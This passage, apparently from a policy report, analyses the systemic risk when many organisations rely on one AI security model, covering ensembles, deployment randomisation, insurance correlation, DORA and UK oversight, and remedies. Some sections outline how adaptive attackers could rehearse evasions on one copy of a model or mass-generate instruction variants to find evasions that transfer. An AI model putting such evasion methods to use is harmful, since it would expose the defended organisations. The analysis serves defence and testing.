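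The theory covers inputs chosen without knowledge of how the models turned out, but an adaptive attacker can search for an input that makes them all fail.

### Which attackers variation can stop

The evidence that ensembles help is strongest when attackers don't adapt, since few of the old attacks that Uchibeke replayed worked on more than two models. It is much weaker when attackers can test their attacks on every model in the ensemble, because attacks refined against the strongest model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition often worked on the others too. Neither study tested models that detect attacks.

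Some evidence, mainly from the simulated power grids, suggests that randomization helps against an attacker who learns by watching. It does little against one who can keep trying unnoticed, so a vendor that can't investigate failed attacks quickly would probably gain more from a better model than from randomization.

Varying each deployment is meant to stop the most worrying attacker, one who develops a single evasion and uses it everywhere. The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. Randomly rearranging a program's memory has stopped real attacks on ordinary software, but an AI model's gaps may not depend on anything the vendor varies. The experiment with handwritten digits also suggests that small changes to a model may leave many of its gaps in place.

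A direct test would be fairly simple. A vendor could make 20 versions of its product and give skilled testers full access to one. Once they had found an evasion, they would try it once on each of the other 19. If it worked on 15 of them, the variation would hardly be worth the effort. If it worked on only one or two, the vendor would have good evidence that variation protects against attackers who rehearse on their own copy of the product.

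The testers should then try again after learning how the vendor creates its versions. If the vendor only rewrites the instructions for an open-weight model, an attacker can write hundreds of similar instructions and look for an evasion that works against nearly all of them. Thousands of versions wouldn't help much against that attack, but private rules and local data might.

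## Why individual buyers do not choose diversity, and what could change that

A hospital that chooses a defensive model mostly affects its own chance of a break-in. The extra harm when many hospitals fail together falls on everyone, including patients and hospitals that chose a different model, so no single buyer has much reason to prevent it.

The earlier worked model shows the problem. In it, 10,000 organisations can all use a model that misses 2% of attacks, or spread themselves over that model and four others that each miss 6%. Suppose the extra harm of a collapse is 30,000 breaches, well above the break-even point of about 17,000, and is spread evenly over all the organisations, so that each suffers the equivalent of three. The table shows the harm to one organisation from 100 attacks, measured in breaches:

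| | Its own breaches | Its share of the extra harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the best model | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Five models, for a user of the best one | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Five models, for a user of another one | 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

Everyone is better off with five models, even the organisations with a worse one. But each of those organisations could cut its harm from 6.4 to 2.4 by moving to the best model, and one move out of 10,000 hardly changes the chance of a collapse. If they all follow this reasoning, each one's harm goes back up to 8.

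Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about financial firms whose failures can spread to each other. In their model, firms that decide separately spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger when damage from one firm can spread further. They see this as a reason for regulation.

But buyers have some selfish reasons to choose a less popular model. In the worked example, repair teams could restore 200 organisations a day, so a user of the shared model could expect about half a day of downtime per attack. A single organisation that switched to a worse model would suffer three times as many breaches, but it would usually be alone in the queue for repairs. If the two models missed attacks independently and each repair took a day, its expected downtime would be less than a tenth of a day. A buyer who mainly fears downtime should therefore prefer an unpopular model.

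Few buyers can deliberately choose diversity, because they often don't know which model a product uses, let alone how many others depend on it. Subsidies such as OpenAI's $1 billion programme also make a popular supplier cheaper. A security manager probably also gets less blame for a failure that hit everyone than for one caused by an unusual choice.

### How a better algorithm can leave two firms worse off

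*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that competing firms can all prefer a shared algorithm and still be worse off for using it, even without an attack or an accident. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

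Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a firm's own judgement. If both firms use it, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm uses its own ranking instead, it gets its first choice whenever the other firm has picked somebody else, and its first choice is better on average than the algorithm's second. A firm will therefore give up its independent ranking only for a more accurate one.

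Suppose the algorithm becomes just accurate enough to make up for this. Each firm adopts it and gains almost nothing by doing so. But its rival also chooses better and leaves worse candidates behind, so both firms end up with less than if neither had used the algorithm.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to an employer. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the models of error that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, a firm's average gain is:

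| | The other firm ranks for itself | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks for itself | $124,100 | $122,800 |
| It uses the algorithm | $127,900 | $123,700 |

Whatever the other firm does, using the algorithm pays better. Yet when both use it, each gets $123,700 instead of $124,100.

The loss is tiny in this example and not much larger in theirs. In one of their examples, with two firms, three candidates and a different model of error, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's gain falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The loss also disappears under some assumptions. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own judgement, both firms gain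 from sharing it.

Later work is also fairly reassuring about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do far better if they take their rivals' behaviour into account instead of following the shared ranking.

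Individual and shared interests also conflict in security, and the quality gap matters there too. A shared model is most likely to leave the group worse off when it is only slightly better than the alternatives, because each buyer still prefers it but the small improvement may not outweigh the shared risk.

The loss in the theorem arises because two employers can't hire the same person. A model that protects one hospital can protect the next one just as well, so the theorem doesn't show that hospitals lose by sharing a defensive model. In security, the loss has to come from simultaneous failures or from attackers who put more effort into a popular target.

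Searching for flaws in shared software is closer to the hiring example. If ten companies scan the same free library, each may prefer the best model, even though together they might find more flaws by using several. Once the library's developers release a fix, everyone who installs it benefits, whoever found the flaw. But the gain from mixing models may be small, as it was in the HoF-Bench tests.

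### Why insurers dislike correlated claims

An insurer has a reason to care about diversity that its clients lack, because it pays when many of them fail together. Suppose it has 10,000 clients, each with a 2% chance per year of losing $1 million. Its expected cost is $200 million a year, or $20,000 per client.

If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never have more than about 245 claims in a year, so a small reserve is enough. If all the clients rely on one model that fails them all at once, the insurer will usually have no claims, but in two years out of 100 it will owe $10 billion. Suppose investors want 8% a year for keeping that much money available. The insurer would have to charge each client more than $90,000, and few would pay that to cover an expected loss of $20,000.

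In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguish correlation between computers inside a firm, which affects how much the firm wants insurance, from correlation between firms with the same insurer, which affects the premium. An insider attack may damage many of one firm's systems without affecting other firms, which makes it fairly easy to insure. Worms such as Blaster and Sasser hit computers at many firms at once. They simulated which combinations of the two correlations allow an insurance market to exist, and estimated realistic correlations using data from decoy computers set up to attract attacks.

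A blind spot in a popular AI model would probably create both kinds of correlation. Clients would want more insurance, and at the same time insurers would have more reason to charge high premiums or refuse coverage.

Insurers generally limit their exposure to such events by capping payouts, excluding some kinds of loss and buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers). They also use catastrophe models to estimate the cost of a very bad year. *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk* (Hervé-Mignucci, 2023) cites an estimate of $14 billion for the world's annual cyber insurance premiums. The same source put the losses from an event expected once in 200 years at $15.6–33.4 billion, so one such event could cost more than two years of premiums. These figures are from before defenders depended heavily on leading AI models.

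In principle, an insurer could give each buyer a reason to consider the shared risk by offering a discount to clients whose defensive model is unusual among its customers. But to price dependence on one AI provider, the insurer would have to know which models its clients' security products use and how often those models miss the same attacks. Even then, the premium would reflect only the losses that the policy covers, which probably don't include harm to patients turned away when an attack closes a hospital.

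### Rules for suppliers that everyone depends on

Financial regulators have the most developed rules on shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU financial authorities designate technology companies as critical and supervise them directly. Banks and insurers must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities began the designation process with the data in these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

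Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the European list of critical ICT third-party providers. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they gave no timetable. The criteria include how important the supplier is to the financial system and whether customers could replace it. Marc Andries, who helps run the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. A company can also volunteer to be listed, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

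Designation subjects a company to scrutiny but does not limit its market share. The authorities review its risk management, security, incident reporting and use of subcontractors (Morgan Lewis, *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers*, 2025). They can demand information, inspect the company and make recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances. It is uncertain how much control this gives Europe over American companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about cloud providers even where the list includes their European subsidiaries.

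Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designated cloud companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is mainly an AI developer or a security company.

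A committee of MPs asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and asked regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury has so far designated cloud providers but not companies such as Anthropic.

Designated companies in Britain must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that these companies must keep regulators and customers informed during an incident. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers and planning for failures.

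These rules fit outages and bad updates better than blind spots. Resilience tests might catch a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in 2024, but an AI model can run without interruption and still miss the same attack at every bank that uses it. The British regime also covers only the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector, so any protection for hospitals or water utilities would be incidental.

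Oversight could increase concentration if banks treat designation as a sign of quality. The FCA warns that designation isn't the same as authorisation. But regulators can examine one shared supplier more thoroughly than dozens of small ones. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point in favour of monoculture in hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find and fix when one algorithm makes every decision.

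British financial firms already rely heavily on third-party AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found it in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to the firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure isn't specific to security.

### What four remedies would cost and prevent

**Disclosure** would be the cheapest measure. A security vendor would tell customers which foundation models its product uses, for which jobs, and what happens when a model is unavailable. It would have to update this information whenever it changed models. Disclosure wouldn't stop any attack by itself, but without it buyers can't avoid a model that many others rely on, and insurers can't charge for using one. Attackers could use a public list to choose which model to rehearse against, so confidential disclosure to customers,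 insurers and regulators seems better. DORA's registers are a useful start, but they may not identify the model if a bank's security vendor buys it from another company.

**Tests of a whole pool of models** would show whether the same attacks work on several of them. Systemic adversarial robustness is one possible measure. This is the only one of the four remedies that could reveal a shared weakness before a criminal uses it. The tests would need skilled attackers and access to restricted models, and they would have to be repeated as new versions came out. A single vendor has little reason to pay for evidence that its product shares a weakness with its rivals'. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could run the tests and give developers time to fix any weaknesses before it published anything.

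A second supplier costs more because an organisation has to buy, tune and test another service. Wraight reports that the payments company Form3 runs its services on several cloud providers at once. Using several AI models in the same way would keep a defender working through an outage or a loss of access. It would also catch some attacks that one model misses, but only if both models checked the same files, which means more false alarms and higher fees. A standby model is cheaper but protects only against outages. Having both models check the same files seems worth the cost for emergency hospitals and payment systems, but not for most shops.

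**Shared reporting of missed attacks** would help against attackers who reuse an evasion over weeks or months, but would do little against a government that attacks everyone on the same day. Suppose five vendors use the same model and have equal numbers of customers, and defenders notice one break-in in 50. If each vendor learns only from its own customers, an average of about 250 break-ins will happen before all five know about the evasion. If they share reports immediately, the average is about 50.

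Experience in finance suggests that compulsory incident reports can reveal shared dependence. The first annual report on incidents under DORA traced a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). For AI defenders, the reports would also need to record which model examined the attack and what it concluded. Companies may resist, because a report can embarrass a vendor or help a customer sue it. Reporting to a confidential central body would reduce this problem, but companies still couldn't report missed attacks that they hadn't noticed.

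Disclosure and reporting look like the best places to start because they are fairly cheap and would be useful even if shared blind spots turned out to be rare. Pool tests should come next, before regulators require many organisations to pay for a second model that might miss the same attacks.

### The objection that forced diversity weakens some defenders

A government could cap the share of defenders that use any one model, much as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. Nagaraj and Lee also want to limit dependence on any single foundation model before something goes wrong, because they think monitoring can't remove the shared risk.

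The obvious objection to the cap is that some organisations would have to use worse models, as 8,000 of the 10,000 do in the worked example. Those with the least money and expertise might end up with the weakest protection. A dental practice, for instance, might be broken into under a policy meant to make the whole health system more resilient. If the extra harm of a collapse were below the break-even point, the cap would do more harm than good overall.

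Supporters of diversity can reply that a rule could require only the most critical organisations to add a second model, so nobody would have to give up the best one. These organisations are usually large enough to run two models properly, and their simultaneous failure would do the most damage. This answers most of the objection, provided the second model can only examine files and block suspicious ones, without broad access that an intruder could exploit. Such a rule wouldn't protect thousands of small organisations from a gap in the model they share, but forcing them onto a worse model probably wouldn't protect them either.

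Vendors could do more for small customers by giving them different variants of the best model, if tests show that the variation works. A vendor with thousands of customers loses more from a mass failure than any one customer does, through lost business and lawsuits. This gives it a stronger incentive to pay for variation, especially if large buyers and insurers ask for proof that an evasion built against one customer won't work on the rest.
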